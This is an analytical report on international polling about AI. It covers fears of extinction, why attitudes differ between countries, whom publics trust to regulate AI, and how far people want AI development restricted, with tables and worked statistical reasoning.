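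Some people fear that AI will destroy humanity but doubt that it will ever surpass human intelligence. In October 2025 YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo, and Android Central reported the results as showing that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% said it was likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. These two majorities must overlap by more than a tenth of all respondents. Those people may fear misuse, or machines that are dangerous without being clever. They may also have answered each question without checking it against the others, which is common in surveys and a good reason not to treat any single figure as a settled belief.

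### A real risk that few people rank first

Far fewer people name AI when nobody has suggested it to them. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

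In 2023 YouGov showed Britons a list of threats and let them pick up to three, and about 17% picked AI or robots. That is eight points more than when people wrote their own answers, but the effect of seeing AI on a list is probably larger. Nearly everyone who wrote their own answers gave three, while most people with the list seem to have picked two, and the list produced lower figures for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities offers two speculative explanations for the difference. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but not say so because it sounds silly.

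Direct questions such as Public First's give the highest estimates of how common the fear is, and open questions give the lowest. A government that wants to predict how people will vote probably needs something nearer the low estimate, because few voters are shown a list of threats when they vote.

Other British polls from 2023 show the same gap between accepting a risk and giving it priority. YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier. That put AI about level with earthquakes and volcanic eruptions (64%) and meteorites (62%), and well behind nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%). YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that, in the week of the Bletchley summit, 18% of Britons said they thought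 first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

These figures would probably be higher today because AI has become more prominent. In the September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, but only 48% wanted development paused.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes a psychological reason for the gap. People tend to avoid reminders of their own death, so warnings about extinction can put off the people they are meant to alarm. This could explain how someone can call the risk significant in a poll and then stop thinking about it. The paper also finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. Events in autumn 2026 partly contradict this account. A post by an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the danger drew more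 than 110 million views, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after that autumn's warnings. But people's views of AI in their own lives changed much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good day to day, little changed from March.

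## Why do attitudes differ between countries?

Most disagreement about AI is among people who live in the same country. Bautista and colleagues modelled the ISSP data from 29 countries and found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI taking jobs.

National differences can be large even when only 6% of the variance in answers lies between countries. Suppose 60% of people agree with a yes-or-no question. The variance of the answers is the share saying yes times the share saying no, or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Six per cent of that is 0.0144, so national percentages would have a standard deviation of √0.0144, or about 12 points. Roughly two-thirds of countries would then fall between 48% and 72%. (The ISSP model works on a logistic scale, where a 6% share gives about 11 points.) This fits the real spread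 in worry about jobs, which ran from about 43% in Finland to about 82% in the Philippines.

A 12-point difference can separate a minority from a majority, which matters to a government, but nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. The share of variation within countries partly reflects careless answers, and the share between countries partly reflects differences in when each country was surveyed.

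Countries also differ more in how excited people are about AI products than in how nervous they are. In Ipsos (2026), the standard deviation across countries is 16 points for the share of people who are excited and 10 points for the share who are nervous. By the arithmetic above, country accounts for about 11% of the variation in excitement and 4% of that in nervousness.

The usual explanations work much better for excitement. The table gives correlations calculated from the same Ipsos figures for 32 countries. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things are unrelated. The English-speaking countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States.

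| National characteristic | Correlation with excitement | Correlation with nervousness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who expect AI to improve their country's economy | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Share who think AI will probably replace their own job within five years | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Share who trust companies that use AI to protect their data | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| English is the main language | −0.49 | 0.69 |

### National income

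Income is the explanation analysts cite most. The Economics Observatory compared Ipsos results with GDP per head, adjusted for local prices. In every country below $36,000, people on the whole expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while people in richer countries were generally more cautious. Singapore was the exception, both rich and optimistic. South Korea looks like another, since 67% of its people saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2026.

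The Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which higher development went with less optimism about AI's economic impact. Its account gives the direction of the association but not its size. The study offers three possible reasons, all hard to test:

- Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills, while richer ones see a threat to existing jobs.
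- Workers in richer countries know information technology better and may be more aware of its dangers.
- Generative AI automates service tasks, which are more common in richer countries.

The third reason cannot fully explain the pattern, which predates ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of eight countries, found that people in developing countries were already more optimistic about AI's future effects. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* reported a similar divide across 28 countries before ChatGPT came out.

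The pattern may partly reflect who answers online surveys. Pew interviewed people face to face in the poorer countries it covered in 2025, and the gap between richer and poorer countries nearly disappears in its results. Based on the national figures that Poushter and colleagues published, an average of 36% of people were mainly concerned about AI in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones. Many people in the middle-income countries gave no answer, including about a quarter of Indians. Among those who did answer, the averages were 37% and 35%. The share who were mainly excited averaged 16% in both groups.

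Other evidence suggests that income does matter. Lippert reports that the income gap does appear in Pew's 2026 survey, which covers more middle-income countries. Brookings' *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* describes the United Nations Development Programme's survey, which reached Indians and Indonesians by telephone. About two-thirds of people in countries below the top tier of human development (a measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy) expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year, compared with a much lower share in the top tier. People can expect to use AI without welcoming it, but this gap is hard to attribute to the use of online panels. Income probably has a real effect that is smaller than it appears in the Ipsos figures.

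It also leaves a lot unexplained. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies. Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them personally, and their net expectation of its effect on the economy was +24 points. The British net expectation of its effect on jobs was −36 points. The two measures differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap between two rich countries.

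### Awareness and the reversal

People in richer countries have heard more about AI. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per head and the share of adults who had heard a lot about it. That share was 47% in the United States, where GDP per head is about $86,000, and 12% in Kenya, where it is about $2,200.

People who have heard more about AI are only slightly more likely to worry about it, so awareness probably doesn't explain much of why rich countries worry more. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot about AI and being mainly concerned is about 0.36, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 8% of the time. More than half of adults in Japan, France and Germany had heard a lot, yet only 28%, 35% and 29% respectively were mainly concerned. In Brazil, 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned.

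Within many countries the relationship runs the other way, as the gap in excitement between well-informed and less informed South Koreans (39% against 19%) shows. Both patterns can hold at once, as this invented example shows:

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| People who have heard a lot | 50% of adults; 40% of them worried | 20% of adults; 20% of them worried |
| Everyone else | 50% of adults; 50% of them worried | 80% of adults; 30% of them worried |
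| Whole country | 45% worried | 28% worried |

In both countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are 10 percentage points less likely to be worried than other people. Yet worry is 17 points higher in the richer country, where more people have heard a lot. The share who have heard a lot is 30 points higher there, which lowers its overall level of worry by 3 points relative to the poorer country. But something else about the richer country raises worry by 20 points in both groups. The ecological fallacy is inferring that a pattern among countries also holds among people.

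The pattern among individuals doesn't prove that information calms people either. In South Korea, 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over, so age could account for much of the difference in excitement. People who already like technology also read more about it.

Familiarity with AI may make people more aware of the dangers of advanced AI without making them more worried about AI in general. GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI?*, reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can worry more about certain risks. YouGov likewise found that regular users of AI tools were more concerned than non-users about human extinction.

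### Expected gain and exposed jobs

People are more excited about AI where they expect their country to gain from it. The correlation, 0.85 in the table, is one of the strongest in this field. To explain it, Ipsos divides countries into those protecting the status quo and those that want to change it, and suggests that people in the second group see technology as a way around broken systems.

The theory is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. People who feel good about AI will tend to predict good economic effects from it, so the two questions may measure the same feeling. National growth figures would be a better test than forecasts, because they don't depend on how respondents feel about AI. Attitudes may also depend on who people think will gain. *What is Work For?* found that only 14% of Britons expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens.

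Rich countries may worry more about AI because their jobs are more exposed to automation. According to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, AI is less likely to affect jobs in low-income countries than in high-income ones. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's June poll, concern about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially acute in advanced economies.

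But in the Ipsos survey, people tended to be more excited about AI in countries where more workers expected it to replace their job, with a correlation of 0.91. In Thailand, 64% of workers thought AI would probably replace their job within five years, as did 60% in Malaysia and 58% in India, compared with 14% in the Netherlands, 15% in Sweden and 16% in Germany.

A belief that AI is powerful probably raises both excitement about it and the expectation that it will replace one's job, since few people would be excited about losing their jobs. Some respondents may also take "replace" to mean that AI will do the dull parts of their work. The online samples in Thailand and India include many urban, educated people, whose jobs are more exposed to AI than those of their compatriots. People's fears for their own jobs also differ from their fears for the economy. Only 25% of Americans expected AI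 to replace their own job, although 71% told Pew that it would reduce the number of jobs.

The Philippines, the most worried country in the ISSP, is not rich, which counts against both income and exposure as explanations. Its large call-centre industry may make it unusually exposed for its income, which would support the exposure theory, but one country can't settle the question.

### English-language media

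Language explains differences in nervousness better than any other factor. In the Ipsos survey, an average of 65% of people in the six English-speaking countries were nervous about AI products, compared with 47% in the other 26. Income doesn't account for the difference. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden are also rich, and an average of about 35% of people there were excited, the same as in the English-speaking countries, but 48% were nervous. Pew found a similar gap, with 46% of people mainly concerned in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, compared with 33% elsewhere.

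One possible cause is that English-speaking countries share news, films and social media, so a warning published in California reaches Dublin and Sydney within hours. Ireland is in the EU and subject to the AI Act, yet 63% of its people were nervous about AI, close to the British 62% and far above the German 41%. Nervousness was also high in India (63%) and Singapore (58%), where many educated people read English.

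Nobody has shown that the media cause these differences. *Bridging perspectives on artificial intelligence* (Mohammadi and Maghsoudi, 2025) analysed social media posts and found that people in high-income countries discussed ethics, governance and automation risks, while those in low-income regions discussed economic problems and access. So public conversations differ, but the posts may reflect existing worries rather than cause them. English-speaking countries also share much besides media, including labour markets with relatively weak job protection, so similar attitudes among them need not come from the media.

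Translation is another possible explanation. "Nervous" is a mild word in English, and a stronger equivalent in German or Japanese would lower agreement there even if people felt the same. Pew worded its question differently and found a smaller gap, so translation may account for part of the Ipsos result. Comparing French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians would help, because they share a federal government and a national economy but follow largely different media.

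### Trust in institutions

People may worry less where they trust companies and governments to keep AI under control. Stanford HAI reports that people in the optimistic countries of South-East Asia also trust their own governments most to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues found that individuals who were more enthusiastic about AI were also generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In the Ipsos figures, trust in companies correlates with excitement (0.78) but not with nervousness.

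The causation could run either way, because people who like AI have less reason to demand a strict regulator. Some of the association could also arise because people in some countries are more inclined to agree with any survey statement. In India, 67% agreed that they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, and 63% agreed that they trusted the tools and so did not check their work, so at least 30% must have agreed with both. In Germany the figures were 54% and 15%. This habit would inflate the link between trust and excitement, and it could hide a real tendency for trusting countries to be less nervous.

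Ipsos calls the United States an outlier for its low trust and high nervousness, and connects this to the Trump administration's stated policy of not regulating AI. That policy can't be the main cause of American nervousness, because Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders are at least as nervous under other governments. Comparing Australia and Greece also weakens the explanation, because the two countries are almost equally concerned about AI but differ widely in trust.

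### Separating the explanations

The evidence for all six explanations is correlational, including the comparisons among individuals that exist for awareness and trust. The explanations also overlap so much that it is hard to tell them apart with 25 or 32 countries. People in rich countries are more aware of AI, rich countries have more jobs exposed to AI, and most English-speaking countries in these surveys are rich. A statistical model with all six causes would have only a handful of countries to estimate each effect.

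Researchers cannot assign a country its income or language, but they can test some other possible causes of public attitudes. They can show randomly assigned groups different news coverage of AI, or ask the same people the same questions before and after a change of government or a wave of layoffs. None of the associations above comes from a test of this kind.

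## Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

In a typical country, more people trust their own government to regulate AI than distrust it. Americans trust theirs much less, and Greeks even less. People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI follows their general opinion of that power more than anything it has done about AI.

### People's own governments

In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55% across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% did not and 12% were unsure. Trust was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%) and lowest in Greece (22%). Americans split almost evenly, with 44% trusting their country and 47% distrusting it.

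In the 30-country survey for Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), an average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI. Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%) were near the top, and the United States was last, at 31%. Ipsos still called the United States an outlier in 2026.

The near-match between Pew's median and Ipsos's average is partly luck, and Indonesia is a better check. Pew's face-to-face result and Ipsos's online result there differ by only two points, so online panels don't seem to inflate trust in the government, whatever their effect on enthusiasm for AI.

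The American results differ much more, by 13 points, perhaps because of the wording. Pew asked about "the United States", which could bring to mind the courts, the states or the country's reputation, while Ipsos asked about the government. In a later Pew survey of 5,119 Americans, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. At most 33% therefore trusted it, which is close to the Ipsos figure and well below Pew's earlier 44%. Some of the drop may also be a real loss of trust, because more than a year passed between the two Pew surveys.

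People can trust their country to regulate AI without having studied what its government is doing. In India, 89% expressed this trust, although 35% had heard nothing about AI and another 19% gave no answer. At least 43% of Indians were therefore in one of those two groups and still trusted their country, and at least 24% trusted it to regulate something they had never heard of. That 24% can only have been expressing confidence in the country or its leaders.

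The same is probably true, to a lesser degree, of people who know more. Among Republicans and independents who lean Republican, 54% trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and independents who lean Democratic. Pew asked in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. In many other countries, too, trust was related to party or to support for the governing coalition. An election could therefore change these figures considerably without any change in AI policy.

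The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people how they feel about governments using AI themselves. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that people who trust public institutions tend to be optimistic about this. The link is weaker across countries, so a high-trust country is not reliably an optimistic one. Respondents were more likely to believe that AI would make public services better and more efficient than that it would be fair, transparent and careful with personal data. Many gave neutral answers or didn't know.

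### The EU, the United States and China

In Pew's 2025 survey, people trusted the EU to regulate AI almost as much as they trusted their own governments. The median share who trusted the EU was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Trust in the EU to regulate AI varies widely among its members. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted it, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians. The French and the Poles were also among the least trusting. The median across the nine member states surveyed was 54%, only six points above the median for non-members, so living under EU law seems to add little trust.

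Even where trust in the EU to regulate AI is low, it can be higher than trust in people's own country. Greeks were almost twice as likely to trust the EU as to trust Greece. Americans were about as likely to trust the EU (43%) as the United States (44%), but fewer distrusted the EU (40%) than the United States (47%).

Outside Europe, Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that majorities trusted the EU in Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia, Australia and Canada, but a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. At least six in ten people trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, and at least half did in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. In 14 other countries, including most of those in Europe, distrust of the United States was more common than trust.

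Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia were the only countries surveyed where more people trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people trusted China. Majorities distrusted it in every European country surveyed except Hungary and Italy.

Kenyans and Nigerians generally trusted the US, the EU and China to regulate AI. Many must have trusted more than one of them, so their trust in China doesn't show that they preferred it to the US or the EU.

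### Why 2025 and 2026 do not make a trend

Pew's 2026 results appear to show China overtaking its rivals. The News International gives medians for seven middle-income countries:

| Regulator | Trust in 2025, median of 25 countries | Trust in 2026, median of seven middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The columns cover different countries, so they can't be subtracted from each other. The report lists five places where people trusted China more than either the United States or the EU: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of the five has a 2025 figure. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that 12 countries and regions answered the question, about a third of the places in the survey.

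The 2025 survey included nine middle-income countries, and the median share trusting China to regulate AI would have been higher in those nine alone than the published 27%. They include the four countries where trust in China exceeded distrust. Mexico's figure was also fairly high, since 32% trusted China even among Mexicans who were mainly concerned about AI. Trust in China was therefore probably a third or higher in five of the nine countries, which would put the median there too and reduce China's apparent gain from 16 points to about ten or less.

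The figures for the United States are misleading in the opposite direction. They barely changed, from 37% to 35%, but in 2025 at least half of the public trusted the United States in five of the nine middle-income countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), so the median for the nine was at least 50%. The fall from that level to 35% may reflect a real loss of trust, or it may only show that Pakistanis and Palestinians trust the United States less than Nigerians and Indians do.

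Some real change in trust is likely. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 42,151 adults between February and May for their general opinion of the United States and China. China was viewed more favourably in 25 of the 36 places, including Canada and Mexico, according to WRVO's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026), which attributes the shift partly to tensions between the Trump administration and American allies. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, told Euronews Next that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, and linked this to the trust figures. Pew would have to repeat the trust question in countries where it asked in 2025 to measure the change.

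*The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) covers another poll, Public First's June 2026 survey, which found China behind on trust. Most respondents thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but fewer trusted it. This is compatible with Pew's findings because the countries Public First surveyed include the United States and Japan, where Pew had found very little trust in China. People can also admire a country's technology without wanting it to regulate AI.

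### What the answers depend on

The table gives the share of each group within a country that trusted a power to regulate AI in 2025.

| Power | Country | More trusting group | Less trusting group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Poland | Favourable view of the EU: 61% | Unfavourable view: 17% | 44 |
| EU | Germany | Not supporters of the AfD: 78% | AfD supporters: 43% | 35 |
| EU | Greece | Mainly excited about AI: 62% | Mainly concerned: 30% | 32 |
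| EU | Netherlands | Left: 85% | Right: 61% | 24 |
| EU | Britain | Education beyond secondary school: 67% | Less education: 49% | 18 |
| United States | Turkey | Favourable view of the US: 57% | Unfavourable view: 12% | 45 |
| United States | Australia | Right: 53% | Left: 15% | 38 |
| United States | Brazil | Mainly excited about AI: 58% | Mainly concerned: 30% | 28 |
| United States | Spain | Right: 45% | Left: 21% | 24 |
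| China | Turkey | Favourable view of China: 55% | Unfavourable view: 21% | 34 |
| China | Spain | Aged under 35: 54% | Aged 50 and over: 21% | 33 |
| China | Mexico | Mainly excited about AI: 56% | Mainly concerned: 32% | 24 |

Pew chose these examples as illustrations, and some are among the widest gaps it found, so typical gaps are smaller. Even so, the two widest gaps in the table are between people with favourable and unfavourable views of the power concerned. This pattern held for the United States in every other country surveyed and for China in all 25. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* again links trust to overall favourability in its 2026 results.

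Regulatory records seem to matter much less. Most Indians and Israelis trusted the United States to regulate AI, while at most a third of Brazilians trusted the EU, even though only the EU had a general AI law.

In 15 countries, eight of them in Europe, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did, and in some countries they trusted the EU less. Supporters of right-wing populist parties, such as the AfD (Alternative for Germany), showed both tendencies. Supporters of other such parties, including National Rally in France, Vox in Spain, Reform UK, Fidesz in Hungary and Brothers of Italy, also trusted the United States more than their compatriots did. Fidesz and Brothers of Italy led their countries' governments when Pew asked, so they had a say in the Council of the EU.

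Party explains only some of the difference between countries. AfD supporters were the least trusting large group in Germany, yet 43% of them trusted the EU to regulate AI, about the same share as among all Greeks or all Italians.

Differences in excitement about AI also can't fully explain why trust varies between countries. People who are more excited about AI tend to have more trust in their own country to regulate it, and in the EU, the United States and China. But only 62% of the most enthusiastic Greeks trusted the EU to regulate AI, a smaller share than among Germans as a whole.

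Age makes the most difference to trust in China. In 19 countries, adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI more than people aged 50 and over did. Uncertainty explains some of that gap, because older people in several of these countries were more likely to say they were unsure.

### What low trust means for policy

Some people who distrust the government on AI may want stricter rules, or a more independent body to enforce them, and doubt that the people in office will provide either. They would welcome a stronger regulator. Others may distrust the government because they think no rule will work, whoever writes it, and would expect a stronger regulator to fail too.

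People mostly don't distrust every regulator, which suggests the second view isn't widespread. In the median country in 2025, far more people trusted their own government to regulate AI than didn't. Democrats trusted the United States under Trump much less than Republicans did, and AfD supporters were wary of the EU but relatively favorable toward the United States. The distrust seems to be of particular institutions and the people who run them.

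American data on expectations of regulation show a similar pattern. About 41% of Americans think federal AI regulation will not go far enough and 27% think it will go too far, according to ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, which draws on Stanford HAI and other large studies. Most of the rest were unsure. The 41% expect less regulation than they want, which almost exactly matches the first kind of distrust. They are still a minority, and the survey doesn't show how many of them also distrust the government.

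Distrusting the government did not necessarily mean preferring to leave AI to the companies. According to The Next Web, 59% of Americans distrusted the companies too, so at least 26% must have distrusted both. Nearly two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the government to stand aside.

Dessewffy reaches a similar conclusion from the Mandate survey of nine countries. Respondents use AI, see its benefits and want regulation but not bans, and Dessewffy blames institutions that have yet to act. That explanation fits the United States better than continental Europe, where the AI Act had been in force for two years when the essay appeared. Europeans who still want regulation may not know about the law or may not have noticed any effect from it.

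Greece best supports the second reading. If 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI and about 40% trusted the EU, then between about 38% and 60% trusted neither, depending on how many trusted both. Some of these people were unsure, but a large share of Greeks probably doubted that either level of government could regulate AI well. Greeks are also among the most worried in Europe, so their worry may not turn into strong pressure for rules.

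On balance the data support the first reading, at least in the United States. Where researchers have measured both trust in government and support for regulation, people who distrust their government are about as likely as others to back regulation. Many would give the job to an independent authority.

Public trust therefore matters more for deciding who should regulate AI than for deciding how strictly. The German and Dutch governments can give the EU powers over AI knowing that most voters trust it with them. The Greek government has a different reason to do so, because Greeks distrust the EU less than they distrust their own government. An American regulator under the president's direct control would start with an 18-point gap in trust between the parties' supporters, and that gap might reverse when the other party won the presidency. The Indian government has the most freedom, because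 the public would trust it whether it passed a strict law or none.

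## How far do different publics want AI development restricted?

Support for regulating AI is high in nearly every country surveyed, but it is a poor guide to how much restriction people want. Chinese and British people support regulation about equally, though of the two, only the British clearly want the rules to put safety ahead of innovation. Evidence on stronger measures, such as a slowdown, a pause or a ban on superintelligence, comes mostly from the United States and western Europe, where answers depend heavily on the conditions stated in the question.

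### An authority to oversee AI

The mildest restriction that pollsters have tested in many countries is a public body to oversee AI. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the four largest Nordic countries, South Korea and the United States. In all 11 countries, a majority supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The article dates the interviews to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another, but both are well before the warnings of September 2026.

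General worry about AI doesn't explain that range. In Pew's 2025 survey, Italians were among the most concerned of 25 publics and South Koreans were the least concerned, yet the two countries tie for the lowest support for an authority. Italians may doubt that a new public body would work, while South Koreans may see less need for one.

A larger study gives the same broad picture. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. They found that 70% thought AI needed regulation, while 43% thought existing laws were adequate. At least 13% must therefore hold both views, so a government can't read all of the 70% as a demand for new laws.

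In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered US voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

### Rules that put safety before innovation

People who agree that AI needs regulation may still disagree about what the rules are for. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, all recruited from online panels. Participants read a short account of the benefits and dangers of AI in one area (the workplace, policing or warfare). Then they saw two proposals for regulating it, chose one, and rated both. They did this three times in each area, which made nine choices per person. A computer put each proposal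 together from three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- who would write the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- the level of the rules, either national or international

This is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so safety proposals and innovation proposals are, on average, alike in everything except their purpose. If people choose one kind more often than chance would explain, the purpose must be the reason.

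Across the seven countries, participants chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. The gap, 12.5 points before rounding, is about four times as large as the gap on either of the other two features.

The 56% understates how often people picked safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. Eight different proposals are possible, which makes 64 pairs. The software left out the eight pairs of identical proposals, and in 24 of the remaining 56 the purpose is the same on both sides. In those pairs a safety proposal can only beat another safety proposal, so the rate is 50% whatever people want. If p is the share choosing safety in the other 32 pairs, then

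(32/56) × p + (24/56) × 50% = 56.3%

and p is about 61%. A public that always chose safety would have produced a gap of 57 points, so 12.5 is a clear but moderate preference.

The table gives the results by country. The third column shows the result of the calculation above for each country's gap. The last two columns are also gaps in percentage points, and "ns" marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

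| Country | Safety over innovation, gap in points | Share choosing safety when the purposes differed | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 69% | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 2.8 | 0.4 (ns) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | −3.0 (ns) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (ns) | 53% | 1.6 (ns) | 5.4 |
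| China | 1.3 (ns) | 51% | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Britons and Germans have a clearly stronger preference than Americans for AI rules that put safety first. Britain and Germany are too close to rank, as are the United States and South Africa. The order is quite different for general worry about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 29% of Germans. Brazilians were almost as worried as Americans in that survey, but they cared much less about whether the rules put safety first.

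Within countries, people who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity had a much larger safety gap than people who saw the opposite. So did people who thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. Chinese participants were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, which fits their small gap.

The results for China and India are not statistically significant, but they rule out a large preference. Given the margins of error, the preference is at most about 3 points in China and about 6 in India. Both are far below the British figure, so the two countries do differ from Britain, even though the direction of their preferences is uncertain. The Indian estimate is less reliable. Only 5% of the Indian sample had little schooling, and the weighting counted some of them more than 17 times to compensate. With such uneven weights, the sample of 2,060 people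 is about as precise as one of 300 evenly weighted people. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries but still small.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth driven by technology. This is plausible but untested. It would also help explain the most surprising Chinese result, which is that participants strongly supported regulation but had no clear preference for rules that favour safety over innovation. On a scale from 1 to 7, Chinese participants agreed more strongly than any others that AI requires regulation (5.59, against 5.54 in Britain and 4.77 in India). They also had the strongest preference for government over firms. Their most popular design had governments writing national rules for safety. The model predicts they would choose it 58% of the time, and would choose the same design with innovation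 as its purpose 57% of the time.

Participants in five of the seven countries preferred international AI rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where participants preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. Seven countries are too few to test whether the same is true of AI, and the preferences are small.

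The smaller preferences also depend on the order of the areas in the survey. Participants considered the workplace, policing and warfare in random order, and their preference for government over firms was about 4 points stronger in the second area than in the first. That preference averaged only 2.9 points over the whole survey, so it must have been close to zero in the first area. The preference for safety did not change significantly with order and was similar across areas, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare.

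The questions are limited evidence of attitudes to advanced AI risk because none of the three areas they cover is the development of frontier AI. Warfare comes closest, since its introduction mentioned weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. It also had the largest safety gap and the strongest preference for international rules. Even there, participants chose the purpose of the rules, not how strict they should be, so someone could want safety rules for military AI and still want the technology to advance quickly.

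Americans favour safety by a wider margin when asked simply to choose between safety and innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, found that 76% prioritised safety and 12% innovation, while 11% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure, 86% chose safety, compared with 65% of Americans in the experiment when the proposals' purposes differed. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the poll followed a week of alarming news. Much of it probably comes from the format, because people in the experiment had to make trade-offs rather than just state a value. The safety proposal might also be the one written by technology firms, for example. Careless answers explain little of the difference, since the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the 39% or so of participants who failed a strict attention check.

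Social position divided people more than ideology did, and left and right hardly differed. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. The first group also favoured government over firms by a margin 8.6 points wider.

### Slower development

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they thought so before the warnings of September 2026. In February the share was about two-thirds, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a higher share from a poll by YouGov and the Economist. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the results of an October poll by the Associated Press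 and the research organisation NORC.

| American poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | | | |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | |

The February and October figures look the same, but the polls offered different answer options, so the match doesn't show that the September alarm changed nothing. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody undecided. If people without a view tend to say "about right" when pressed, the October poll would have found fewer unsure people and more satisfied ones even if opinion had not changed. The three polls are not enough to tell whether the share of Americans who want a slower pace rose in the autumn.

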